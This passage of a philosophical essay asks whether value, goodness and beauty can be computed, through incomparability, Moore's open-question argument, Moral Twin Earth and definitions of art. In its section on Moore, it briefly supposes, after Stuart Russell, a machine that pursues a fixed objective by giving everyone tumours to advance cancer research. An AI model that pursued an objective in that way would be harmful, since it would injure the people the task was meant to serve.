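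No single score can represent this ranking, because it is incomplete, but a short program can compute it. The program calculates each photograph's total at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Totals change in a straight line as the weight changes, so a photograph that is ahead at both weights is also ahead at every weight in between. The program prints "better", "worse" or "equal" when the totals justify it and "not ranked" otherwise. For A and B it prints "not ranked", which is correct under the society's rule.

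Whether value has gaps is thus a separate question from whether a program can compute it, since an incomplete ordering can be computable and a complete one can be uncomputable. Suppose we rank every computer program that halts when run on its own text above every program that does not, and treat programs within each group as equal. This ordering is complete, and the scores 1 and 0 represent it, but Turing's theorem implies that no program can compute it.

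### What "not ranked" might mean

Philosophers who accept the program's output can still disagree about what it means. If the sceptic is right, one weight is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose it is 0.53. Then A is slightly better than B, and "not ranked" means only that the society does not know this. The gap in the ranking is tentative in Sen's sense, and a program that used 0.53 would fill it.

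Raz thinks that such options are incomparable. In his view, it is false that A is better, false that B is better and false that they are equal, and there is nothing more to find out. Chang agrees that all three statements are false but argues that the options are still comparable, because there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang's argument concerns Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, and concludes, working back up the line, that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither is more creative and they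 are not equally creative, some other relation must hold between them.

We can build a similar line of photographs, all with 5 for originality. With a craft score of 6.9, a photograph is worse than B at every weight. With 7.0, it ties with B when craft counts for 0.6, and the program prints "not ranked", so a difference of a tenth of a point removes the ranking. Anyone who takes "not ranked" to mean "incomparable" will conclude that Chang's principle is false, while Chang will take it to mean "on a par". The two sides would agree on everything the program prints except the name of the fourth answer. They also disagree about choice, since Chang thinks a choice between options on a par can be justified but a choice between incomparable options cannot.

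John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), argues that the gap is only vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours in between it is unclear whether they are redder. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague word has many admissible sharp meanings, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. For the photographs, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives "better" one sharp meaning. "A is better than B" is true at 0.6 and false at 0.4, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "Either one of them is better or they are equal" is true at every weight, so it is definitely true, whereas Raz and Chang must say it is false.

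Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of gap. His argument relied on the "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, and Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't care how large they are beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

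Broome's remaining case rests partly on differences of degree. A is better than B only if craft has a weight above 0.5, but A+ is better than B if craft has a weight above about 0.46. A+ therefore comes closer than A to being better than B, as we would expect of an improved print. If it were simply false that A is better than B and simply false that A+ is, vagueness would not produce this difference. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, because the difference could have another explanation.

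Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She replies that settling a hard comparison by arbitrary stipulation leaves the substantive question open. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing of substance is left to discuss. But if the jury tosses a coin and declares A better than B, it is still natural to ask how the two photographs really compare. This matches how hard choices feel, although someone who thinks one photograph is better but nobody knows which would expect the same feeling.

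If Raz or Chang is right, "not ranked" correctly reports a definite fact. If Broome is right, the question "Is A better than B?" has no correct yes-or-no answer, which is close to open-endedness. The program can report this too, if something determines the range of weights. A photograph with 9.6 for craft and 5 for originality scores higher than B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but lower at 0.39. If nothing makes 0.4 rather than 0.39 the correct lower limit, then nothing makes "better" rather than "not ranked" the correct output, and the result depends on the programmer's choice.

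### Choosing without a ranking

A program can choose between photographs that it can't rank. Sen proposed that a choice is rational if no alternative is better than the chosen option. This rules out only A, which is worse than A+, so the society may give the prize to A+ or B.

Following this rule one choice at a time can leave the society worse off. Suppose it owns A+ and a dealer offers B in exchange. B is not worse, so the society accepts. The dealer then offers A for B, and the society accepts again because A is not worse than B. It now owns A, which is worse than the print it started with, although neither exchange was for something worse. A program could avoid this by recording each item it gives up and refusing anything worse than one of them. Chang's solution for people is to commit to one of two options that are on a par, which creates a new reason to stay with it.

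Chang applies her view to artificial intelligence too. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she objects to the assumption that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, which she thinks may hold for lengths and weights but is false of values. She warns that AI design is heading for systems that do not fit human values. A system that maximises a single number relies on this assumption, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. But Chang also leads a project, described in *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law, to change how AI systems process decisions that involve values. The project makes sense only if some other kind of program could do better, so she objects to single scores rather than to computation.

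### Can anyone complete the list of dimensions?

The program that compared A and B counted only craft and originality. A more radical claim is that nobody can complete the list of relevant dimensions, because something new may always turn out to matter. Suppose the society learns that B's scene was staged and adds a score for candour, with 9 for A and 2 for B. If candour counts for a fifth of the total and the rest is divided between craft and originality as before, A scores at least 6.76 and B at most 5.84, so A is now better at every weight. The old output, "not ranked", was a mistake if candour mattered all along, but it was correct for the concept as it then stood if the society has only now decided to count candour.

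In *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, Erich Rast (2024) offers a way to test the claim. He calls a property better-making, for a given value and two objects, if having it is enough to make one object better than the other, which lacks it. If two kitchen knives are otherwise alike, a sharper blade might be such a property. Rast argues that whenever one thing is better than another, there must be a better-making property, because it would be absurd to call a knife better while denying that anything about it makes it better.

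This gives every comparison a property, but it doesn't show that one finite list of properties covers all comparisons. Similarly, every train traveller has a destination, but a short list of stations may not cover all travellers. Rast's theory assumes that overall value combines a finite number of narrower values, such as sharpness and quality of handle, but his argument about the knife doesn't support this assumption.

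Rast's definitions do not show that the list is endless in a troublesome way either. He notes that if knife a is better than b, and b is better than c, the two comparisons need different better-making properties, because b must lack the first property and have the second. An endless series of increasingly sharp knives would therefore need infinitely many properties. But these could all be degrees of sharpness, which is a single dimension, and a program could compare any two of the knives by measuring their blades.

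Rast also discusses people who disagree about which dimensions count. One customer thinks a product's packaging is irrelevant to how good the product is, and another thinks it is an essential part of the purchase. According to Rast, such people hold rival theories of the value in question, and we should compare these theories like any others, by how well they explain things and how coherent they are. If this method always produced a winner, there would be a correct list of dimensions, and the society's trouble with candour would be that it did not yet know the list.

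But Rast's method may not always identify a best theory. Andersson and Herlitz point out that one scientific theory may have more observations in its favour while a rival is simpler, with neither better overall. The same could be true of theories of beauty. Suppose a theory on which candour matters explains more of our judgments, and a theory on which it doesn't is simpler. If neither theory is better overall, Rast's method does not settle whether candour belongs on the list.

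Chang's argument also requires a fixed list of considerations. She allows that "goodness as a career" may be no more than such a list, but the list must stay the same from one step to the next. If the jury adds candour after comparing A with B and before comparing A+ with B, the two comparisons use different criteria, and together they don't show whether A and B are equal. So the small-improvement argument can show that, on a given list, neither option is better and they are not equal, but it can't show that the list is open to new considerations.

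A program can compare two options even when the list of dimensions is endless, if a rule generates the dimensions one after another and the program can always determine when it has found all those that matter to the pair. Someone who thinks the open list makes value uncomputable must therefore show either that no such rule and test exist, or that for some new dimensions it is not yet determined whether they matter.

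## Why a definition of "good" leaves a question open

If we had a correct definition of "good", we wouldn't need an open-ended list of dimensions. If "good" meant "maximises pleasure", the photography society would value candour only to the extent that it affected people's pleasure, and a programmer would know what to compute. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no such definition can be correct. His open-question argument appears in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*.

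### Moore's argument

Suppose that Ann would produce more pleasure by breaking her promise than by doing anything else. Someone can know this and still wonder whether breaking it would be good. If "good" meant "maximises pleasure", they would be wondering whether what maximises pleasure maximises pleasure, which nobody who understands the words can wonder. Moore thought that the same argument worked against "whatever definition may be offered", and concluded that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define.

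Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, sets out the premises that the argument needs. Applied to pleasure, it runs as follows.

1. Competent speakers can doubt whether what maximises pleasure is good.
2. If two expressions have the same meaning, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. Therefore "good" does not mean "maximises pleasure".
4. If two expressions differ in meaning, they stand for different properties.
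5. Therefore goodness is not the property of maximising pleasure.

Moore's conclusion covers every definition of "good" in non-moral terms, including those nobody has thought of yet. But Sinclair (2019) points out in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* that Moore supports this generalisation only with examples.

One of Moore's examples is the definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire". A smoker who wishes she had no craving for cigarettes desires them but does not desire to desire them, so on this definition cigarettes are not good for her. Pigden traces the definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge, and suggests that Moore may have devised the open-question argument to deal with it. Moore already had another argument, against people who define "good" as, say, "more evolved" and then urge everyone to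 promote what is more evolved because it is good. On their own definition, they are only telling people that the more evolved is more evolved, which is no reason to do anything. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thinks that this argument exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without refuting naturalism. Russell had not made this mistake, because he was explaining what "good" means, not urging anyone to pursue what they desire to desire. Moore could still ask him whether it is good to desire to desire a particular thing.

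### Good moves in chess and elsewhere

Sparks applies Moore's point to machines. For a chess player who is trying to win, a good move is just one that makes winning more likely. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program could in principle work out which moves win against any defence. But this definition works only because the player's aim is fixed in advance. The winning move may be a poor choice if the opponent is a small child who is about to give up chess. A machine that acts in the world at large has no aim fixed in this way, and whatever objective its designers choose, one can still ask whether pursuing that objective is good.

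Sparks starts from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem, which is that a machine pursuing a fixed objective can produce arbitrarily bad results. A machine told to cure cancer might give everyone tumours so that it could run more experiments. Russell's remedy is a machine that begins uncertain about what people want and learns their preferences from their behaviour. Sparks objects that people can share evil preferences, as whole societies did when they preferred to keep some groups subservient. We can therefore still ask whether an action that satisfies a preference is good.

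According to Sparks, such machines lack "reflective distance", the ability to treat one's own motives as options that one may reject. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, cannot question whether the reward is worth pursuing. Sparks thinks moral judgment requires reflective distance, but he sees no reason why a machine could never have it.

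The Midas cases are only limited evidence that value can't be computed. Giving everyone tumours is clearly not good, so "maximise progress against cancer" is the wrong objective, but some other objective might be the right one. Even if Sparks is right about what it takes to make a judgment, a program without reflective distance could still produce correct verdicts, just as a pocket calculator adds 7 and 5 correctly without reflecting on the answer.

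### Does Moore assume his conclusion?

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If a question counts as open when the meanings of its words do not settle the answer, then anyone who calls "Is what maximises pleasure good?" open is already claiming that "good" does not mean "maximises pleasure". Someone who defines "good" that way will deny that the question is open.

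Pigden defends Moore by treating a question as open when people who understand the words can still doubt the answer. A hedonist can accept that people have such doubts without giving up their definition of "good". But the argument then works only if competent speakers always recognise when two expressions mean the same, which is doubtful. Most people have to draw a family tree to work out that the child of their father's second cousin is their third cousin, even though this follows from the meanings of the words.

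The assumption also leads to the paradox of analysis. A philosopher who analyses a concept offers a longer phrase with the same meaning. If every competent speaker can see that the meanings are the same, nobody learns anything from the analysis. If some cannot, the assumption implies that the analysis is wrong. No analysis could then be both correct and informative, which would have made much of Moore's own philosophy pointless. Anyone who thinks an analysis can be both must therefore give up the assumption. Without it, people's doubts about a definition of "good" do not refute the definition.

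The doubts may still be evidence against the definition. In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defended a version of the definition Moore had attacked, in which something is valuable, roughly, if we would desire to desire it under ideal conditions. Lewis asked doubters to describe something good that ideal people would not value. Pigden answers with a case from science fiction, in which humans will spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach unless they die out. Their extinction might be good from the point of view of the universe, but Pigden thinks that even ideal humans would never come to desire it. If we can conceive of this, "good" probably does not mean what Lewis thought.

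This weaker argument has to be made separately for each definition, and its conclusion is only probable. A defender of Lewis could also reply that ideal people who understood the whole situation would want humanity to end. The evidence is also much weaker for long definitions. If someone defined "good" by a million-line program, everyone could doubt the definition, because nobody could hold it in mind.

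### Identities found by inquiry

A person can understand the word "water" and still doubt that water is H2O. Chemists had to discover this and could not have learned it just by reflecting on the word. So two expressions can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing. Naturalist realists, who hold that moral facts are objective and belong to the natural world, think that goodness might turn out to be a natural property in the same way.

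Philosophers who think "good" refers to a natural property need to explain how it could do so when its users cannot identify that property. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) describes Richard Boyd's explanation that a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use. For example, people learned to recognise water, corrected one another's mistakes and deferred to experts. Because the stuff they were dealing with was H2O, their beliefs about "water" tended to become true of H2O. If some natural property has guided the use of "good" in a similar way, "good" refers to that property. David Brink suggests that the property may consist in meeting human needs and wants and developing human capacities.

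Horgan and Timmons read Boyd's account as requiring a single property to regulate the use of "right". Suppose instead that its use depends partly on how much happiness an act produces and partly on whether the act keeps a promise. Boyd's account would then give no answer when the two conflict, as they may in Ann's case. If nothing else settled what "right" refers to, the concept would be open-ended in such cases.

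Frank Jackson took another route. He kept the idea that moral words have definitions but denied that a correct definition must be obvious. On his account, moral words get their meaning from their places in "mature folk morality", the theory that people would reach by criticising and improving their present moral beliefs. Suppose, absurdly, that the mature theory contained only three sentences:

- Keeping a promise is right unless someone would suffer badly as a result.
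- It is fair to blame people who knowingly do what is not right.
- Most people feel some pull towards doing what is right.

We define the moral words by first replacing "right" with R and "fair" with F. The theory becomes the claim that there are two properties, R and F, such that keeping a promise has R unless someone would suffer badly, blaming people who knowingly do what lacks R has F, and most people feel some pull towards doing what has R. We then define rightness as the property that fits R's place in this claim, and fairness as the one that fits F's. The claim contains no moral words, so the definitions are not circular, even though the original theory uses "right" to explain "fair".

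Jackson can therefore explain why every definition of "good" seems open to doubt. Nobody has the mature theory yet, and even with it, finding the property that fits each place might take a lot of work. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* argues that analytical naturalism of Jackson's kind rests on a mistake, though perhaps not the one Moore alleged. Jackson's account also depends on people's moral theories converging as they mature. If they developed into several rival theories, or if two properties fitted the same place equally well, there would be no single property for a program to compute.

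### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons replied to the naturalists with a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. When a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "Water is XYZ", both are correct because they are talking about different liquids, and once they learn the chemistry they have nothing left to argue about.

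Suppose that the happiness an act produces regulates the word "right" on Earth, while conformity to strict duties, such as keeping promises, regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth says it is right for Ann to stay with her sick father, and a local says it is not, because she gave her word. On Boyd's account, their words refer to different properties and both statements can be true, as with "water". Yet the two speakers seem to disagree about what Ann should do, and learning how each planet uses the word would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not work like "water". Hill (2014), in *Synthetic Reductionism in Moral Philosophy*, reads this as an extension of Moore's argument. Even if we know which natural property regulates our use of "right", we can still ask whether acts with that property are right.

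*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers naturalists three answers. The first is that the story leaves out too much, and the impression of disagreement fades when someone fills in the details. The second is that if we take the story's stipulations seriously, we have reason to revise that impression. The third is to combine naturalism about moral judgments with the view that the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude. The visitor and the local would then disagree about what to do about Ann, even if they were both right about the properties their words refer to.

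Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism, the family of views that includes Jackson's. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, takes an Aristotelian approach that goes back to Peter Geach, who held that "good" always means good as a thing of some kind, as in "good knife". The chess example raises a difficulty for this approach, because an action may be good as a chess move but bad as a way of treating a child, and the player still has to decide what to do. Hill is sympathetic to the view that moral properties are identical with properties that non-moral words can express, even though moral and non-moral words differ in meaning. He considers several replies by philosophers who share this sympathy, including Brink, and concludes that none succeeds.

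Some philosophers have proposed that the words on both planets refer to the same property, because one candidate property is more natural, meaning it marks a deeper division in the world. Matti Eklund objects with an example about taste. Two communities might use "tasty" for different foods, and the property one community picks out might happen to match a division in chemistry, but that would not show that this community had better taste.

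Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that a version of the problem remains even if realists are right about language. Suppose Ann knows that she ought to stay with her father. She also knows that she "twin-ought" to help her friend, where "twin-ought" stands for the property that people on Moral Twin Earth refer to. She must still decide which to act on. It doesn't help her to say that she ought to do what she ought to do, because it is equally true that she twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do. A realist might answer that knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this settling is another fact, it also has a twin, and if it is a commitment, Ann's commitment closes the question, not her knowledge.

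This argument applies to facts of every kind. Clarke-Doane quotes Simon Blackburn to make this point: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". So the argument gives no special reason to think that there are no facts about goodness or that a program couldn't compute them. If one program always computed correctly what people ought to do, and another always computed correctly what they twin-ought to do, somebody would still have to decide which program to obey, but both would be computing what their designers intended.

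### What this means for computability

Even if Moore's argument were sound, goodness might still be computable. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different properties, but every triangle with one has the other. Goodness could likewise differ from every natural property and still belong to exactly the same things as one of them. Moore allowed that what we desire to desire may always be good, and perhaps even the converse, although he doubted it.

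Whether a program can decide a set depends only on which items belong to the set. For example, a program can test whether a number is a multiple of nine by checking whether the sum of its digits is. The digits of 5,274 add up to 18, so the program outputs "yes", which is correct because 5,274 is 9 times 586. Someone who has never seen a proof that the method works may doubt the answer, but the program is still correct. Similarly, if goodness were identical with a natural property that some program can compute, that program would compute goodness even if competent speakers still doubted the identity.

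Naturalism doesn't guarantee computability either. In Englert and colleagues' railway example, whether software is safe is a natural fact, but no program can determine it for all software. If rightness depended on facts of this kind, it could be entirely natural and still undecidable.

Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer and R. M. Hare agreed with Moore that nobody can define "good" in natural terms, but they denied that it stands for a property. Ayer thought that people use it to express emotion, and Hare thought that they use it to prescribe. If they are right, there is no set of good things whose membership a program could decide. But the open question alone does not establish non-cognitivism, because people could doubt proposed definitions in the same way if "good" stood for a simple property, as Moore believed, or for a natural property that nobody has identified.

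Moore's argument shows a limit on what a definition written into a program can establish. Suppose an engineer proves that a program always picks the option that maximises pleasure. To conclude that it picks the right option, she also needs the premise that whatever maximises pleasure is right. Adding a line of code that defines "right" as "maximises pleasure" doesn't establish that premise, because the line only determines how the program uses the word. If Jackson is correct, some such premise may be true because of what "right" means, but she would still have to establish it by working through moral cases and principles. A human judge who announced her own definition of "right" would need to do the same work before anyone had reason to accept her verdicts.

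## Beauty and art: concepts without a complete set of conditions

A program that judges beauty needs a rule that gives correct verdicts, though the rule need not define "beautiful". Early in the eighteenth century, a group of literary theorists in continental Europe known as *les géomètres* hoped to find such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) quotes one of them, Terrasson, who wrote in 1715 that critics should approach literature as Descartes had approached physics, and that mathematics was the best preparation for doing so. On this view, people infer from principles that a poem is beautiful. Birkhoff revived the hope two centuries later with his formula.

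Jean-Baptiste Dubos argued in 1719 that people judge poems and pictures much as they judge a ragout. They taste it, without first settling the geometrical principles of taste or checking the proportions of the ingredients. But he also wrote that the taster can tell whether the cook followed the rules of his art. His example therefore allows for rules and shows only that the diner doesn't need to know them.

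A play is more complicated than a ragout, and nobody can take it in without some reasoning. David Hume accepted that people may need a good deal of reasoning to understand a work, but he held that their response, once they understand it, is a feeling and not a further inference.

Immanuel Kant went further in 1790, writing that if a play displeased him and someone cited the critics' rules to prove it beautiful, he would stop his ears and sooner believe that the rules were false. Yet he thought that calling something beautiful does more than report a liking. If Clara enjoys sweet wine and Ben doesn't, neither is mistaken, but if she calls a photograph beautiful, she claims that everyone ought to agree. Adams (2011) says in *A Balanced Reality for Aesthetic Properties* that we base such judgments on subjective responses but claim universal validity for them.

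These two features are hard to combine. If Clara's judgment rested on a determinate concept, one that supplies a test as "even number" does, she could prove it to Ben. If it rested on no concept at all, she would have no right to expect his agreement. Kant proposed that it rests on an indeterminate concept, which entitles her to expect agreement but gives her no test. He traced the pleasure in beauty to a free play between imagination and understanding, powers that everyone shares.

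Kant's argument concerns how a person arrives at a judgment of taste. Like Naukkarinen's demand that judges see the object for themselves, it does not rule out a formula that agrees with every sound judgment.

### Delicate, graceful and insipid

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, called a term aesthetic if people need taste or perceptiveness to apply it. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and slim, but a person may see this and still miss that it is delicate. The vase is delicate because of features like its pale colour and curving lines, but Sibley argued that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees that a thing is delicate.

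According to Sibley, "delicate" has no sufficient conditions, not even the looser kinds that some concepts without a strict definition have. A strict definition is possible for "square", since any figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" is looser because nobody can list every relevant ability. But skill at chess can only count towards intelligence, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. Offer and acceptance make a valid contract unless something such as fraud defeats it. Paleness, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are just as typical of insipid and anaemic ones, so a vase with all of these features may be washed out rather than delicate.

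He did accept that features can rule a term out. A painting that consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, for example, cannot be gaudy.

Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, thinks that Sibley claimed too much. Someone who hears that a cathedral has pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses can conclude that it is Gothic without seeing it. If the actors in a play repeat its first three minutes unchanged for two hours, we can be reasonably sure that the play is boring. Kulka would therefore limit Sibley's thesis to terms of praise, such as "beautiful" and "well balanced". The play is a weaker counterexample than the cathedral, because its description doesn't guarantee that it is boring, and some audiences enjoy extreme repetition. But it does show that a description in non-aesthetic terms can make an aesthetic verdict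 more likely.

The philosopher Eddy Zemach raised an objection that matters more for programs. We can describe a painting with a long list of sets of three numbers, two for a place on the canvas and one for its colour. The list contains no aesthetic words, yet someone could make a faithful copy from it. If the copy is beautiful, the list must have contained enough information to determine that it is.

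Kulka concedes this but replies that a complete list fits only one painting, so it gives a fact about that painting, not a general rule. He also denies that a nearly complete list is nearly as good. If someone redrew the line between the Mona Lisa's lips, more than 99 per cent of the triads would stay the same, but the mysterious smile would be gone.

A program, however, can have the complete list. For example, a program can test whether an image contains an even number of black pixels. If one pixel is hidden, the others don't determine the answer, and two images that pass may look nothing alike, yet the rule is only one line long. The Mona Lisa example therefore shows that beauty can depend on tiny details, but it leaves open whether a rule connects those details to beauty.

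Kulka's other arguments have a similar weakness. Zemach compared a snob without taste to a colour-blind physicist, who can pick out red objects by measuring wavelengths. Kulka answers that red objects share a physical property, whereas a crowd scene by Bellini, a portrait by Jawlensky and a still life by Braque can all be well balanced and share nothing else. But pure yellow light looks the same as a suitable mixture of red and green light, although they have no wavelength in common, and a short calculation predicts the match. Balanced paintings might also follow a rule that nobody would notice by listing their features.

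He also argues that if there were sufficient conditions for beauty, somebody could write a manual for producing masterpieces, and it would be a bestseller. The lack of such a manual is some evidence that nobody knows any sufficient conditions, but they may still exist. People may not have discovered them, or may be unable to turn them into instructions, since a test for beauty need not provide a quick way to find something that passes it. A program might also have learned the rule from examples without anyone being able to put it into words.

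Sibley's thesis is thus mainly about codifiability. He denies that anyone can state a rule, based on features like paleness and slimness, that a person without taste could use to pick out delicate things. But he assumes throughout that some vases really are delicate and others only insipid. If so, "delicate" may apply to a definite set of things, and the thesis doesn't support the claim that the concept is open-ended.

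As with a perfect forgery, listing all of a work's colours may not fully describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an art form imagined by the philosopher Kendall Walton, called "guernicas". These works have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces stick out from the wall like relief maps. People who saw Picasso's flat version as one of these works would find it cold or lifeless rather than violent and dynamic. Walton held that it is violent and dynamic, because Picasso intended it as a painting and his society had an established category of paintings. Both facts were already fixed when Picasso made the picture, so they add to the program's input but don't leave the verdict open.

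Sibley (2001) also separates aesthetic judgments from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. Even if the photography society knew which entries were graceful and which were gaudy, it would still have to decide which one was best.

### Open texture

People often confuse the question of whether a rule can identify beautiful things with the question of whether "art" can be defined. A sunset may be beautiful without being art, and many works of art are not beautiful. The best-known argument that "art" has no definition concerns new cases and resembles a point the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann made in 1945 about ordinary empirical words.

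Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life in conditions where normal cats stay dead. It could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He also imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our existing use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether the words apply in these cases.

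Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over whether to apply it to ordinary piles of sand. They rarely hesitate over whether to call something gold, but they might if something strange enough turned up. More precise rules can reduce vagueness, but a new rule for "gold" would cover only the oddities its author had thought of. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all.

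This reason is not enough by itself. Nobody has thought of every whole number, but the rule for "even" covers them all. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly distinguish points about what words mean from points about what people know. "Gold" may also cover more than its users foresee. If it refers to the element whose atoms have 79 protons, as many philosophers now think, we can find out whether the radiating substance is gold by counting the protons in its atoms. Waismann could reply with a stranger case, perhaps a substance whose atoms gain and lose protons from hour to hour. But he would have to show that the meaning of "gold" leaves the case unsettled, not merely that the case would surprise us.

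### Does *Fountain* call for a decision?

Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, applied a similar idea to art. Philosophers had defined art as significant form, the expression of emotion or a kind of intuition, and each definition left out something that supporters of the others considered central. Weitz thought they were all wrong to look for conditions that every work of art meets and nothing else does.

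Weitz borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had asked what all games have in common. Some games involve winning and losing, some involve skill and some are amusing, but Wittgenstein found no feature shared by all of them, only overlapping similarities like those of build, eye colour and temperament among members of a family. Weitz thought the same was true of works of art.

Weitz called a concept open if we can imagine a case that would require us to decide whether to extend it. In his view, critics who ask whether James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* is a novel notice that it resembles accepted novels in some ways and not in others, and decide whether the resemblance is close enough, rather than checking the book against a definition. Outside logic and mathematics, a concept is closed only if someone draws a boundary for a special purpose. "Surviving Greek tragedy" is closed because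 all the plays it covers already exist, so a program could recognise them from a list. The broader concept of tragedy is open because a future playwright may write one with no hero.

Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a good test of this account. In 1917 Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt" and submitted it to an exhibition in New York whose organisers had promised to show whatever members sent. The directors argued over it and refused to display it. Major museums now exhibit replicas that Duchamp authorised in the 1960s.

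Weitz held that the things people call art are usually artefacts, made with skill and imagination, that present some arrangement of elements to the senses. The urinal was an artefact made with skill, but by a factory worker who was not trying to make art. Duchamp chose it, then titled it and submitted it for exhibition as a sculptor would, but he did not shape it. According to Weitz, no further fact could settle whether these similarities were enough. The directors decided against extending the term "art" to *Fountain*, but later curators chose to extend it.

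The same history also fits the view that *Fountain* was a work of art from the start and the directors made a mistake. Weitz is right that someone had to decide, but a football referee also has to decide whether the ball crossed the line, and there is a fact about whether it did. To show that "art" is open-ended, Weitz needs to show that nothing in 1917 made either answer correct.

### Definitions that allow for novelty

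Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, objected to both halves of Weitz's argument. He began by noting that three strangers with the same round head and deep-set eyes resemble each other but are not a family. Members of a family have common ancestors, which one cannot see in their faces. Games may also share something that nobody can see by watching the moves. A person dealing cards into piles may be playing patience or telling fortunes, and a wrestling match may look like an angry fight. Mandelbaum suggested that the difference might lie in the activity's purpose, such as absorbing people who have nothing practical to gain.

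A work of art might likewise be art because of a relation between the object, its maker and an audience. This would help explain how *Fountain* could be art when other urinals of the same model, which looked just like it, were not. The philosopher Arthur Danto concluded that its beauty could not explain why it was art, because if one of two identical urinals was beautiful, the other had to be as well. His conclusion assumes that beauty depends only on how things look, which Walton's example gives us some reason to doubt. But if the assumption is correct, even a perfect test for beauty would not distinguish *Fountain* from the other urinals.

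Mandelbaum also denied that new kinds of art must change the definition of art. A good definition of "representational painting", written when all such paintings showed myths or religious scenes, would still have covered the first still life. Similarly, a definition of art written before the invention of the camera might have covered photography, because photographs can satisfy the same interests as paintings and critics can judge them by the same kinds of standard. If photographers had only ever taken passport pictures, the definition would have excluded photography, and Mandelbaum doubted that even a defender of open concepts would have wanted to count it as art.

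His argument shows that new kinds of art can appear while the conditions for being art stay fixed, so Weitz could not infer from the constant arrival of new works that art is logically impossible to define. He did not claim to have a correct definition himself.

The American philosopher George Dickie proposed the kind of definition Mandelbaum had in mind. In his 1974 version, a work of art is an artefact that someone acting on behalf of the artworld has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. The artworld is the loose institution of artists, curators, critics and their public. Duchamp was an artist and offered the urinal for exhibition, so on Dickie's definition *Fountain* was art in 1917, whatever the directors thought. The definition doesn't need to change when artists start to exhibit urinals or, later, sets of instructions. Similarly, nobody knows who will marry next year, but the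 new marriages will not change what "married" means.

Weitz denied that a work of art must even be an artefact, since he thought a piece of driftwood could be a lovely sculpture. Dickie answered that driftwood can become an artefact when someone picks it up and displays it. A more serious difficulty is that no official decides who or what belongs to the artworld. If a plumber had joined the exhibiting society and submitted the same urinal as a joke, it is unclear whether he would have been acting on behalf of the artworld. Galleries belong to the artworld and dog shows do not, although people display things for others to appreciate at both. If nothing settles such questions, then "artworld" is open-ended and so is Dickie's definition.

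If someone did settle them, a program with full records of who had submitted what, and in what role, could determine which objects were works of art but not which were good, because a candidate for appreciation may not deserve any.

### Concepts that people contest

Weitz noticed that people use "work of art" both to classify things and to praise them. When they use it as praise, they often build a favourite standard into the definition, so a dispute over the definition is then a dispute over what to value. He thought Clive Bell's theory of significant form, for example, was really a recommendation to look at line and colour at a time when critics cared mostly about a picture's subject.

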